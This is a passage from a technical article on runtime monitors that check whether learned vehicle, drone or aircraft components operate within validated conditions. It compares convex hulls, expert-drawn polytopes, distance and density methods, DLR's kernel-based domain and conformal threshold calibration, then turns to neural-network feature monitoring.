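The second condition stands for $n$ equations, one per variable. For 1,000 points in 10 variables, the solver has 1,000 unknown weights and 11 equations. The point $x$ is in the hull if the solver finds suitable weights, and outside if it shows that none exist. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) uses this test, which is the first phase of a standard method for solving linear programs. That phase looks for any workable solution. The solver would normally go on to improve it, but this test only needs to find out whether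 one exists.

Whenever no weights exist, the solver can also show why by reporting an inequality that all the validated points satisfy and the new condition violates. For Q1, it could report the limit on 2 × speed + 7 × rain. A driver couldn't do much with that, but a slightly different linear program can find the highest speed that the hull allows in the current rain, and "slow to 47 km/h" is as clear as any message from a range check. With ten variables, a reviewer may struggle to see what a violated inequality means physically.

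The monitor has to solve this problem each time conditions change. A team can shorten the calculation by discarding every validated point that isn't a corner of the hull, since those points don't affect its shape. But a linear-program solver is still much more complicated than a pair of comparisons, and anyone certifying the monitor would need evidence that the solver always finishes in time and handles rounding errors correctly near the boundary.

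### Regions drawn by experts

A region with flat sides is called a polytope. Engineers can derive one from data or write its inequalities themselves, much as they would write the conditional rules in the previous section.

Aviation has long used regions like this. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed in which an aircraft should operate. Its example is an irregular hexagon. Some combinations at the corners of the surrounding rectangle fall outside the hexagon, even though the altitude and speed are each within range. The paper calls these "infeasible corner cases".

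Inside this envelope they define a smaller region for a learned component that operates only during takeoff. The region is a pentagon covering speeds from 0 to 0.4 times the speed of sound and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. They then suppose that too few takeoffs below sea level are available for training, and restrict the model to altitudes of at least 0 feet. They also point out that heavy cargo aircraft often exceed this region's speed limit during takeoff. If the developers meant the component to serve those aircraft too, the region was too small from the beginning.

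*One Stack, Diverse Vehicles* (Nenchev, 2025) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Its ODD covers three variables: the gap and the two vehicles' speeds. The speeds may lie between 1 and 130 km/h. The gap must be at least 5 metres and no larger than the sensor's range, which is 200 or 220 metres depending on the hardware. A joint limit also requires the gap to be at least the distance the car covers in 0.9 seconds.

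At 50 km/h that distance is 12.5 metres, and at 130 km/h it is 32.5 metres. Separate limits would accept a gap of 5 metres at 130 km/h, which the car would cover in 0.14 seconds.

A car can satisfy every one of these limits and still be about to crash. For example, the limits allow a car to travel at 130 km/h, 33 metres behind a vehicle moving at 1 km/h. Even at the strongest braking in Nenchev's model, 4 m/s², the car would need about 160 metres to slow to the other vehicle's speed. Nenchev therefore calculates a smaller polytope inside the ODD, consisting of the states from which the car can always remain within the limits, for each of three hardware configurations with different delays. One configuration has the largest polytope of the three, mainly because it updates its controls every 0.1 seconds instead of 0.2.

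This calculation covers every state in the region, which testing cannot do, but it holds only under the model's assumptions. One of these is that the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than 1 m/s², which rules out emergency braking. Nenchev uses the result to check software before release and recommends combining it with real driving data. A monitor in the car could evaluate the same inequalities, but the guarantee would still depend on these assumptions.

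An expert's polytope and a hull of test data can look identical, but the polytope describes the declared ODD, which may include conditions that nobody has tested, while the hull is an estimate of the validated region. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, consider polytopes suitable for expert-defined ODDs but not for constructing an ODD from data, because a hull may enclose conditions outside the true domain.

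### Bad records, holes and failed tests

A hull is sensitive to its outermost points. Suppose that a recording error adds a fifth validated condition at 110 km/h in 20 mm/h of rain. The hull of the five points is then the full rectangle, so the monitor accepts Q1 and everything else that the range checks accept, and the joint test adds no benefit. Adding more correct records can't fix this, because a hull never shrinks when points are added.

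Such errors are easy to make. The drone log in the previous section stored altitude in millimetres, so a script that failed to convert one flight would record altitudes 1,000 times too high. An error that large would be easy to spot. Kaakai and colleagues warn about errors that fall inside the domain, which are hard to distinguish from good data, but these don't affect a hull because a point inside it doesn't change its shape. The dangerous errors are plausible values just outside the hull, because they enlarge it and are hard to notice.

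A team can look for these by removing each corner in turn and measuring how much the hull shrinks. Removing the false point would shrink the accepted area by 32%, so that record is worth checking by hand. Automatically discarding the most extreme points would also remove genuine tests at the edge of the domain, which are often the most informative.

Even a correctly recorded run may be weak evidence. A vehicle that crashes once in every 50 runs at 110 km/h in 20 mm/h of rain has a 98% chance of completing a single run there safely. That one safe run affects the hull's shape as much as a thousand would, because the hull depends only on which conditions were tested, not on how many times. To allow for this, a team has to set a minimum number of successful runs before a condition can count as validated.

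Another weakness of the hull is that it includes points with no test nearby, such as Q2, which lies between tested conditions. The validated condition closest to Q2 in speed is C, which differs by 20 km/h and has twice the rain. Q2 is probably fine if performance changes gradually, but some failures occur only in the middle of a range. For example, a drone's frame might shake badly at one rotor speed but be steady at lower and higher speeds. A hull or range check based on tests on either side would include the bad speed.

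Even if the team tests Q2 and the vehicle crashes, the hull still accepts Q2, because Q2 remains a weighted average of A, B and C, and a hull can't exclude a point in its interior. Christensen and colleagues demonstrated this problem with data from aircraft collision avoidance, where a hull accepted 55% of the test points from a region they had deliberately excluded.

One remedy is to split the domain into several convex pieces and accept a condition if it lies in any of them. Christensen and colleagues describe an ODD as a union of convex polytopes for this reason, and some neural-network monitors similarly use unions of boxes. Deciding where to split is difficult. If the team separates its four tests into dry conditions (A and B) and heavy rain (C and D), the two hulls shrink to line segments, one at 0 mm/h and the other at 20 mm/h. The monitor would then reject Q2, but it would also reject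 a stationary car in light drizzle. Using more pieces leaves less untested space inside the hulls, but the team needs more tests to cover the domain.

### Categories and clocks

A weighted average has to be meaningful for every variable, and it isn't for categories such as road type. If a designer numbers motorways as 1, city streets as 2 and country roads as 3, tests on motorways and country roads could place an untested city street inside the hull. With a different numbering, the same street might be outside.

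The usual solution in statistics is to give each road type its own variable, which is 1 for that type and 0 for the others. This removes the false ordering, but it also makes the monitor behave as though each road type had its own hull. A new condition on a city street has a 1 in the city variable, and a weighted average of the tests can equal 1 there only if all the weight is on city-street tests.

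Using a separate hull for each combination of road and lighting conditions is sensible, since success in rain on motorways may be weak evidence of success in rain in the city. However, it requires a lot of testing. Five road types, four kinds of lighting and three kinds of road surface make 60 combinations, and each needs enough tests to form its own hull. If a combination has no tests, the method rejects it at every speed and in every kind of weather.

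Circular variables also cause trouble. If a vehicle has performed safely at 11 p.m. and 1 a.m., a hull that records the hour as a number from 0 to 24 will include noon, which is halfway between 23 and 1. Counting the hours from noon fixes this example, because the two tests are then at 11 and 13. Wind direction has the same problem, but there may be no convenient place to start counting if the tests cover most of the compass. For many such variables, it is simpler to use lists or ranges and keep the hull for quantities like speed, rainfall and visibility.

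### Boxes grow too large and hulls too small

Range checks and hulls err in opposite directions as the number of variables increases. Suppose the true domain is a ball that just touches every side of the box formed by the range checks. With two variables, the ball is a disc that fills 79% of a square. With five it fills 16% of the box, and with ten only 0.25%. The other 99.75% consists of combinations that pass every range check but lie outside the domain. Real domains aren't balls, and a vehicle may rarely visit the corners of the box, so these figures show how much of the box can lie outside the domain but don't give the rate of missed exits.

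A hull has the opposite problem of missing most of the domain unless the number of tests is enormous. In a ball with many dimensions, nearly all the volume is close to the surface. The outermost tenth of the radius contains 19% of a disc, 65% of a 10-dimensional ball and more than 99.99% of a 100-dimensional one. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses this concentration to explain why a new point so often falls outside the hull of earlier ones, even when they all come from the same source.

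Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, measured the effect on three standard collections of images. They ran the images through a trained neural network, picked 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 internal features at random, and counted how many test images lay in the hull of the training images:

| Collection | Training images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
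|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The test images were ordinary members of the same collections, so a monitor that flagged images outside this hull would be wrong to flag them. Even with a million examples, it would raise a false alarm on 10% of ImageNet's test images when using 10 features and on 99% when using 30.

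This problem remains even if real conditions vary in only a few independent ways. Successive readings in the helicopter weight estimator, for instance, are usually similar. Balestriero and colleagues tested artificial points on a single curve that bends through many dimensions, and the number of points needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions. The growth depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data, so relationships between variables help only if they are exactly linear, and sensor noise alone is enough to prevent that.

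The paper also states a theorem, which it attributes to Bárány and Füredi (1988), about points spread evenly through a ball. In the paper's version, as the number of variables $n$ grows, a new point is almost certain to lie in the hull if the sample has more than $2^{n/2}/n$ points, and almost certain to lie outside if it has fewer. For 100 variables the threshold is about 11 trillion points. A test programme could not realistically collect that many, and a short argument shows that the true threshold is far higher.

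Take a ball of radius 1 centred on the origin, and let $x$ be any point in the hull of $v_1, \dots, v_N$. Since $x$ is a weighted average of the $v_i$, the number $x \cdot x$ is the same weighted average of the numbers $v_i \cdot x$. At least one of them must therefore satisfy $v_i \cdot x \ge x \cdot x$. This is the condition for $x$ to lie in the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the origin to $v_i$. Each smaller ball has a radius of at most ½, so it fills at most $1/2^n$ of the large one. Together, the $N$ small balls cover the whole hull, and so

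$$\text{share of the ball inside the hull} \le \frac{N}{2^n}.$$

A hull therefore needs at least $2^{99}$ points, or about $6 \times 10^{29}$, to cover even half of a 100-dimensional ball. The lower threshold seems to come from the related question of how many points a sample can have before some of them stop being corners of its hull. Correcting the threshold strengthens the paper's conclusion.

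The bound is also useful for smaller problems, such as the helicopter's 14 parameters at a single moment, where 1,000 tests could cover at most 6% of a ball-shaped domain. With all 350 inputs, the hull has no volume if there are fewer than 351 tests, because that few points always lie in a flat slice of the space. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* calls the hull "ultimately useless" when there are more dimensions than observations, since a new point will almost never fall exactly in that slice.

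Researchers disagree about how to interpret "extrapolation". Balestriero and colleagues note that modern networks perform very well on images outside the hull, and conclude that whether an input is inside or outside is a poor guide to performance. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that image classifiers extrapolate, even with 64 features, but describes the extent as "significant yet limited", referring to how far outside the hull the images are. Both views imply that, for a monitor with many variables, being just outside the hull is weak evidence of danger.

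The hull is therefore most useful for a few measured conditions that interact, with separate limits for the rest. A team could test speed, rainfall and visibility jointly and keep a simple range for battery temperature. This needs far fewer tests than a hull of every variable, but like the range check, it misses interactions between the variables in the hull and those left out. Even a small hull gives only a yes-or-no result. The monitor raises the same flag for a car doing 76 km/h in 10 mm/h of rain, which is 1 km/h over the limit, and for Q1, which is 53 km/h over the limit for its rainfall.

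## Measuring distance or density relative to validated conditions

A convex hull can include conditions far from any that were tested. Distance and density methods are stricter and count a condition as validated only if tests were done close to it. They also give each condition a score rather than a yes-or-no answer, so the monitor can warn early as the vehicle drifts away from tested conditions.

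### Why evidence should be nearby

This view assumes that performance usually changes gradually, so a success at one condition is good evidence about similar conditions and weaker evidence about distant ones. Suppose a team has tested a delivery robot on icy pavements at −10 to −5 °C and on dry ones at 20 to 30 °C. A hull around these tests includes 2 °C, when a film of water on melting ice may be slipperier than anything in the tests. A distance monitor can flag 2 °C because the nearest test is 7 degrees away.

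*A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also objects to convex hulls because they can include regions with no data, such as the middle of a circle of points. The paper, which studies models that predict material properties, favors density over distance because an ordinary distance may treat a point near one outlying example almost the same as a point near many.

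To estimate the validated region, a team needs to use the conditions of its successful tests, because those tests are evidence of performance. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes estimating the distribution of the training inputs as one way to define part of an ODD, but that distribution doesn't show where the system performed well.

Local methods can also cope better than hulls with many related variables. If all conditions lie along one curve through a 100-dimensional space, 1,000 evenly spaced tests leave gaps of about a thousandth of the curve's length, however many dimensions it bends through. A hull would need an impractically large number of tests. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes a density estimate by Zeni and colleagues that uses this advantage. The estimate relates the number of a new point's nearest neighbours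 to the volume of the ball that holds them, calculating that volume using the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the data vary. Local methods lose this advantage when the variables are independent. Testing every combination of ten variables at five values each would take almost 10 million tests.

### The nearest validated condition

The simplest of these monitors measures the distance from the new condition $x$ to the closest validated condition $v_i$ and accepts $x$ if that distance is at most $r$:

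$$\min_i \lVert x - v_i \rVert \le r.$$

The accepted region is the union of balls of radius $r$, one around each validated condition. It can have holes or separate clusters where the balls don't overlap.

In the speed and rain example, the two variables have different units, so each needs dividing by its tested range first (110 km/h and 20 mm/h). Q1 then differs from C by 60/110 in speed and 2/20 in rain, and Q2 by 20/110 and 10/20:

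$$\sqrt{0.545^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.55, \qquad \sqrt{0.182^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.53.$$

C is the nearest validated condition to both Q1 and Q2. The hull separates them because Q2 lies between the tested conditions and Q1 lies beyond them, but distance measures only how far each is from C, not in which direction. Q1 involves driving much faster than C in almost the same rain, whereas Q2 involves driving a little faster in half the rain, which is probably less dangerous. A threshold of 0.54 would separate the two, but nothing in the test data supports that number over 0.5 or 0.6.

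*Domain based classification* (2016) sets the radius $r$ to the largest nearest-neighbour distance in the training data. This is the smallest radius at which the monitor would accept every training point using only the other points. For the four validated conditions, $r$ is 1, because A and B are each a full range away from their nearest neighbours. The monitor would then accept Q1, Q2 and also 200 km/h on a dry road, which is 0.82 from B. With hundreds of closely spaced tests, the radius would be much smaller, though a single isolated test could still enlarge it around every point.

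Giving different points different radii avoids that problem. *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain* (Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues, 2013) gives each training compound its own threshold. How the designer sets these thresholds matters a lot. Suppose each ball reaches as far as the nearest other test. The balls around C and D shrink to a radius of 0.36, so C no longer covers Q1. But the ball around B keeps its radius of 1 and still covers Q1, which is 0.90 away. The monitor would therefore accept 100 km/h in heavy rain because of a test on a dry road. To avoid this, an isolated test should get a small ball.

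### The effect of scaling

The hull's decisions don't change when a designer switches from km/h to another unit of speed. Distances do change unless the designer rescales the variables:

| Scaling | Q1: nearest test and distance | Q2: nearest test and distance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers, speed in km/h | B, 20.6 | C, 22.4 |
| Raw numbers, speed in m/s | C, 16.8 | C, 11.4 |
| Each variable divided by its range | C, 0.55 | C, 0.53 |

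Q1 appears more familiar than Q2 when speed is in km/h, but Q2 appears much more familiar when speed is in m/s, even though the vehicle and the weather are unchanged.

Dividing by the range removes the units, but it also assumes that a speed difference of 110 km/h matters as much as a rainfall difference of 20 mm/h. The range depends on the most extreme tests, so one additional test at 40 mm/h would halve every scaled difference in rainfall. Schultz and colleagues divide each variable by its standard deviation, a measure of typical spread that is less sensitive to a single extreme value.

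Neither method of scaling reflects how much a variable affects safety. An engineer who knows that 10 km/h of extra speed lengthens braking about as much as a certain amount of rain could scale the two variables so that these changes count equally. A reviewer could then question those numbers as they would question a conditional rule. If the team derives the scales only from the data, a large difference in something harmless, such as the colour of the road surface, can outweigh a small difference in something dangerous.

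### Distance from the average

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a condition lies from the average of all the validated ones, $\mu$, while allowing for how widely each variable spreads and how the variables vary together. The matrix $S$, called the covariance matrix, records that spread and those correlations:

$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top} S^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

For two variables, conditions at equal Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the validated conditions form an ellipse, which is tilted if the variables are correlated. If fast driving in the tests usually happened in dry weather, for example, fast driving in rain counts as more unusual than either alone. Changing the units does not affect the distance, because the covariance matrix changes with them.

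The average of the four tests is 37.5 km/h in 10 mm/h. C and D are 0.96 from this average, and A and B are 1.44 from it. If the monitor accepts distances up to 1.44, it flags Q1 at 1.74 and accepts Q2 at 0.47, the same results as with the hull.

Q2 scores better than any condition the team tested because it is near the average. This contradicts the principle that a condition should have test evidence nearby. For the delivery robot, temperatures between the two clusters would likewise score best. The ellipse also extends beyond the tested conditions, so it accepts 10 km/h in 25 mm/h of rain, although the team never tested in rain above 20 mm/h.

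Mahalanobis distance is therefore better suited to quantities that cluster around one typical value. The DLR team that flew the person detector used a distance of this kind for image properties, which tend to vary together. Chemists use a closely related quantity, leverage, to flag compounds far from the centre of a model's training data, as in *Linear Residual Network Modeling for Anti-HIV-1 Activity Prediction*. Data with several clusters need a more flexible model, such as a Gaussian mixture, which fits several ellipses instead of one.

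### Adding up the evidence around a point

Kernel density estimation places a small bump, called a kernel, on every validated condition and adds the bumps together. With the common bell-shaped kernel, the score is proportional to

$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - v_i \rVert^2}{2h^2}\right),$$

where $h$ is the width of the bumps. A high score means that there are many tests nearby, and the monitor flags conditions whose score is too low. Unlike the nearest-neighbour distance, this score is affected by every test in the area.

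Whether the monitor flags a novel combination depends largely on the width. With the scaled variables and a width of 0.5, Q1 scores 0.96 and Q2 scores 1.64. If the threshold is the lowest score of any validated condition, which is 1.21 for B, the monitor accepts Q2 and flags Q1. This is because all four tests contribute moderately to Q2's score, while Q1's score comes mostly from C. With a width of 0.2, Q1 scores 0.02 and Q2 scores 0.03 against a threshold of 1.00, so the monitor flags both.

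A one-class support vector machine (SVM) uses similar bumps but gives each its own weight $w_i$, and accepts $x$ if

$$\sum_i w_i \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - v_i \rVert^2}{2h^2}\right) \ge \rho.$$

An optimisation sets the weights and the threshold $\rho$ so that the boundary encloses most of the data. In large datasets many weights are zero, so the monitor only needs to store the points with nonzero weights. The designer sets a parameter that limits the share of the data left outside the boundary, which allows the method to exclude some bad records.

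*Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (2020) compared the SVM with a hull on eight case studies, with that limit set to 3%. The SVM reproduced holes and separate clusters in the data, whereas the hull filled in the holes and the gaps between clusters. The SVM also left out regions with few data points.

The methods give quite different answers when applied to the same four tests:

| Monitor | Accepts if | Q1 | Q2 |
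|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | at most 1.00 | 0.55, accepts | 0.53, accepts |
| Mahalanobis | at most 1.44 | 1.74, flags | 0.47, accepts |
| Kernel density, width 0.5 | at least 1.21 | 0.96, flags | 1.64, accepts |
| Kernel density, width 0.2 | at least 1.00 | 0.02, flags | 0.03, flags |
| One-class SVM, width 0.5 | at least 1.00 | 0.55, flags | 1.04, accepts |

(The SVM scores are rescaled so that all four validated conditions score exactly 1.)

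Four tests are far too few for any of these methods, and the methods would agree more often with hundreds. But where tests are sparse, as they usually are for unusual combinations of conditions, the designer's choice of width or radius still determines the result.

### Whether low density predicts errors

Measuring how familiar conditions are is useful for monitoring only if systems perform worse in unfamiliar ones. The best evidence that they do comes from models in chemistry and materials science, where researchers can compare predictions with known answers.

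Schultz and colleagues tested several kinds of model on four materials datasets and one artificial dataset, using test sets increasingly different from the training data. Predictions generally had large errors where the density was low, and the models' estimates of their own uncertainty were unreliable there. The density measure separated good predictions from bad ones for most, but not all, of the datasets and models. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* reports that Zeni and colleagues found a similar relationship between low density and error in models of how atoms interact.

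Sahigara and colleagues found more mixed results in their comparison of chemical models. Density, like the hull, rejected so many compounds that the models were of limited use. Distance measures rejected fewer, but with some of them the models were less accurate on the accepted compounds.

These models predict a number from a fixed list of inputs, so the findings may not carry over to a vehicle that steers and brakes. Low density also indicates higher risk only on average, so a robot may be safe in an unfamiliar empty car park and struggle in a familiar crowded one.

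### DLR's kernel-based domain

Christensen and colleagues at DLR have adapted kernels specifically to the construction of an ODD from recorded data. They start with conditions labelled as inside the domain, which they call anchors, and give each anchor $v_i$ a local affinity that is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance:

$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{(x_k - v_{ik})^2}{s_{ik}^2}\right).$$

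Here $s_{ik}$ is the width of anchor $i$'s kernel along variable $k$. The method then combines the local affinities into one score between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr).$$

This is the formula for the chance that at least one of several independent events happens. Two anchors that each have a local affinity of 0.5 together give 0.75, so several moderately close tests can support a condition that none of them would support alone. The result measures how much support the data provide, not the probability that the vehicle is safe.

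The data set the widths. Let $\tilde d$ be the median distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour, and let $d_{ik}$ be the distance between anchor $i$ and its nearest neighbour along variable $k$. Apart from a tiny lower limit that prevents numerical problems, the width satisfies

$$s_{ik}^2 = \tilde d^{\,2} \ln N \cdot \exp(-d_{ik}/\tilde d).$$

With 1,000 anchors, the widest kernels are about 2.6 times the median gap, wide enough to cover the space between ordinary neighbours. If an anchor's nearest neighbour is five median gaps away along some variable, its kernel is only 8% as wide. An isolated record therefore has little influence on its surroundings, unlike in the earlier example, where B's ball reached as far as Q1.

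If each width comes from the single nearest anchor, the four validated conditions give Q1 an affinity of about 0.90 and Q2 about 0.96. A threshold of 0.5 accepts both, and a threshold of 0.95 accepts only Q2. As with the simpler methods, the formula provides a ranking, but the decision depends on the threshold.

Christensen and colleagues prove that the accepted region approaches the true domain as the number of anchors grows, if the anchors are spread evenly over the domain. Without the data-based widths, adding anchors can enlarge the margin of wrongly accepted conditions around the domain, because the edges of many kernels add up. In one experiment, this margin grew from 1.0 to 3.4 with fixed widths but shrank to 0.1 with data-based widths. Ordinary driving records aren't spread this evenly, since a vehicle may make thousands of dry commutes for every trip in a storm.

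A parked car that records its conditions ten times a second would produce thousands of copies of one anchor. The copies would inflate that anchor's influence and shrink the median gap to almost nothing, which would distort every kernel. The method therefore merges records that the sensors can't distinguish. Merging prevents the distortion, but it also makes one safe run at a given condition count as much as a thousand, a weakness that a hull shares.

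### Known conditions outside the domain

A team may also have records from outside the domain, such as failed tests. The hull had no way to use these, and continued to accept Q2 even after a crash there. The kernel method uses them as follows:

1. The developer sets a maximum affinity for outside points, such as 0.01.
2. The software finds the outside point with the highest affinity.
3. If that affinity is above the maximum, the software shrinks the kernel that contributes most to it.
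4. It repeats the last two steps until every outside point is below the maximum.

The procedure always finishes because each kernel needs only a limited number of reductions. It succeeded in all 72 configurations tested on artificial domains. Of the separate points inside the domain that passed before the adjustment, at most 5% failed after it.

The limit applies only at the recorded outside points. Conditions very near them will usually have low affinity too, but the region can still include unsafe conditions that were never recorded or were wrongly labelled as inside.

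### Setting the threshold from held-out data

Every method in this section needs a threshold. Conformal calibration sets it using data the developer has held out, and guarantees a limit on false alarms without assuming that conditions follow a particular distribution.

The developer first picks a false-alarm budget $\varepsilon$ and calculates the affinity of $M$ held-out conditions from inside the domain. The threshold $\hat\zeta$ is the $k$th lowest of these affinities, where

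$$k = \lfloor \varepsilon (M+1) \rfloor.$$

With 999 held-out conditions and a budget of 5%, $k$ is 50. If a new condition comes from the same source as the held-out ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible places in the ranking. The chance that it falls below the 50th lowest is therefore at most 50 in 1,000:

$$P\bigl(\alpha(x_{\text{new}}) < \hat\zeta\bigr) \le \frac{k}{M+1} \le \varepsilon.$$

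The calculation works only if $k$ is at least 1, so a budget of 10% needs at least 9 held-out conditions and a budget of 0.1% needs at least 999. A team with four tests can't use it for a budget below 20%, even if it holds out all four.

In Christensen and colleagues' artificial tests, the observed false-alarm rates were close to the budgets. A budget of 1% gave rates of 0.6% to 1.1%, and a budget of 10% gave 9.9% to 10.4%. The monitor excluded 93.6% to 99.8% of the points outside the domain, but this result isn't guaranteed, because conformal calibration limits false alarms and not missed exits.

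The guarantee also depends on the held-out conditions being representative. Suppose a team drives ten routes and holds out readings at random. Each held-out reading then has a nearly identical anchor recorded a moment earlier on the same drive, so its affinity is very high and the threshold is too strict. New drives would cause more false alarms than the budget allows. Holding out complete drives avoids this, although the guarantee is then less exact because readings within a drive still resemble one another.

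Researchers have applied the same idea to learned components in control systems. A method presented at ICCPS, a conference on computer-controlled physical systems, uses conformal calibration to control the false-alarm rate of a detector fast enough for use during operation. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* goes further by combining evidence over time. It converts each reading into a p-value, which is roughly the share of calibration examples at least as unusual as that reading. It then calculates

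$$M_t = \int_0^1 \prod_{k=1}^{t} \epsilon\, p_k^{\epsilon - 1}\, d\epsilon,$$

which grows when many p-values are small. To see how, take $\epsilon = 0.5$ alone. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, while a p-value of 1 halves it. One odd reading soon fades, but three in a row at 0.01 multiply the product by 125. The monitor keeps a running total of $M_t$, subtracts a fixed amount at each step so that ordinary readings don't accumulate, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The scores in that work come from a neural network, but the same calculation would work with affinities or distances.

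### Comparisons with the hull

Christensen and colleagues tested their method on artificial two-dimensional domains with known boundaries, using 1,000 anchors and a threshold of 0.5. Overlap here is the area the accepted region shares with the true domain, divided by the area that either covers, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Domain | Overlap, hull | Overlap, kernels | Outside points accepted, hull | Outside points accepted, kernels |
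|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.898 | 0.892 | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Two separate discs | 0.488 | 0.855 | 3.7% | 0.6% |
| Banana | 0.338 | 0.775 | 8.0% | 1.2% |

The hull does as well on the ring because the hole is small, with a radius of 1 inside a ring of radius 4, or a sixteenth of the disc. The kernel method accepts more outside points, but they form a thin border around the domain, on average 0.14 from the true boundary. The hull's errors are on average 0.36 from it, as expected if they fill the hole. If the hole represented conditions in which the vehicle crashes, a high overlap would be weak evidence that the hull is safe to use.

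The hull performs much worse on the discs and the banana because it includes both the gap between the discs and the hollow of the banana's curve. Many of its errors there lie far from any safe condition.

DLR's kernel method is not clearly more accurate than other local methods. On each of five artificial domains, at least one standard method, usually kernel density estimation or a Gaussian mixture, scored higher on a threshold-independent measure of how well it ranked inside points above outside ones. A simple distance based on the five nearest anchors scored within about 0.002 of DLR's method on all five domains, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The stronger arguments for DLR's method are that it produces the same region every time the calculation is repeated and that it can use outside points.

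The one-class SVM did very well on the two discs but scored 0.337 on the banana, almost as low as the hull's 0.332, and did worse than the hull on the ring. By contrast, it succeeded in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, which chose the kernel width differently. A monitor that can represent holes in principle may therefore fail to do so with automatically chosen settings.

A more realistic test used records from a system that tells aircraft when to climb or descend to avoid a collision. The researchers removed all 62,192 records in which the other aircraft was within 300 feet vertically and at most 8 seconds from its closest approach. The remaining records still included small vertical gaps and short times, but not together, so a check of each variable's range would probably have accepted almost everything in the excluded region.

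The hull accepted 54.7% of test points from that region. The kernel method accepted 4.2% when it had only inside records, and 0.55% after the team supplied the excluded records as outside points. The 4.2% figure better indicates how the method would handle combinations that nobody has identified, because to reach 0.55% the team had to know where the excluded region was and already have tens of thousands of examples from it.

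### More dimensions and unvisited conditions

The kernel method did badly on an artificial domain with five variables. At the same threshold of 0.5, it accepted 86% of the points outside the domain. The formula for combining affinities explains why. If 1,000 anchors each contribute a local affinity of only 0.005, the combined affinity is

$$1 - 0.995^{1000} \approx 0.993.$$

A condition that is far from every test can therefore get a high score just because there are many tests. This happens more easily with more variables, because more anchors then lie within a few typical gaps of any point. The scores still rank conditions fairly well, but the useful thresholds are very close to 1. Conformal calibration can find these thresholds, and it excluded over 93% of outside points in several cases, including the one with five variables. Narrower kernels also help, but Christensen and colleagues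 have not yet found a general rule for how much to narrow them.

Users can therefore easily set the threshold wrong. The usage example for DLR's tool on PyPI, a public repository of Python software, sets it by hand at 0.8 for data with four variables. For the aircraft data, calibration that allowed a 10% false-alarm rate produced thresholds of 0.992 and 0.986.

At those thresholds, the monitor almost never accepted a point outside the known domain, but it rejected 41% of the points inside the domain for the climb-or-descend system and 54% for a companion system that advises turning left or right. These rates can exceed the 10% budget because the budget applies to new conditions that occur as often as they did in the recorded data. Half of the test points came instead from across the permitted ranges and a small margin outside them, including combinations that never occurred in the recorded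 flights. The other half were slightly altered copies of recorded states.

The researchers defined the known domain in this test as a set of separate ranges and counted every combination within them as inside, which makes the rejected points false alarms. But if the monitor is supposed to represent the validated region, many of those rejections are correct, because nobody has evidence of how the system performs in those combinations.

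## Watching the inputs and internal features of a neural network

Range checks, hulls and distance measures all work on a list of variables chosen in advance. A camera image may also show conditions that are not on the list, such as a smear on the lens, glare from a wet road or an unfamiliar kind of vehicle. Any of these can cause a neural network to misread the image while speed, rainfall and every other listed variable stay in range. Neural-network monitors therefore check the image itself or the numbers that the network computes from it.

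Networks also make mistakes inside their ODD. Kaakai and Raffi (2023) point out that a developer may want 99.9% of predictions to be correct throughout the ODD, but many published models struggle to exceed 99%. They consider running a monitor alongside the model a practical way to manage the remaining risk.

### Changes in appearance and changes in content

In a covariate shift, the inputs look different from the training data, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, a network trained on daytime images may receive images taken at night, in which pedestrians look different but should still be classified as pedestrians. Hodge and colleagues list other causes, including more fog than the designers expected and a worn camera mount that lets the camera vibrate. In a semantic shift, the input contains something new, such as an animal that belongs to none of the network's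 classes.

A few properties of the whole image can reveal many covariate shifts. For the drone that looked for people on a landing pad, Torens and colleagues chose brightness, saturation, entropy and edges after interviewing machine-perception experts. Brightness is the average grey value divided by 255. To measure edges, the software applies a filter that responds to abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, then calculates the share of pixels with a response of at least 25 out of 255. The team fitted a curve to each property's values in the training images and set a cutoff where there were too few examples to trust the network.

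This range check on the image responds only to the properties it measures. It can miss a moose, because an image of a moose can have the same brightness and edges as an image of a car. Detecting the moose requires some representation of what the image contains, which the network already computes.

### From an image to a feature vector

The drone's network takes images of 1280 by 960 pixels, or about 3.7 million numbers if each pixel has three colour values. A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which combines the previous layer's numbers and passes on the results. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones to larger shapes and parts of objects. The list of numbers from a late layer is called a feature vector. Training tends to give similar objects similar vectors, although nobody assigns a meaning to each number.

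An image can contain many objects, so an object detector needs a vector for each. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, works in four steps:

1. A first group of layers, called the backbone, turns the image into a map of features.
2. A second network proposes regions that might contain an object.
3. The detector condenses each region into a vector of fixed length.
4. The final layers turn that vector into a class, such as "car", and a rectangle around the object.

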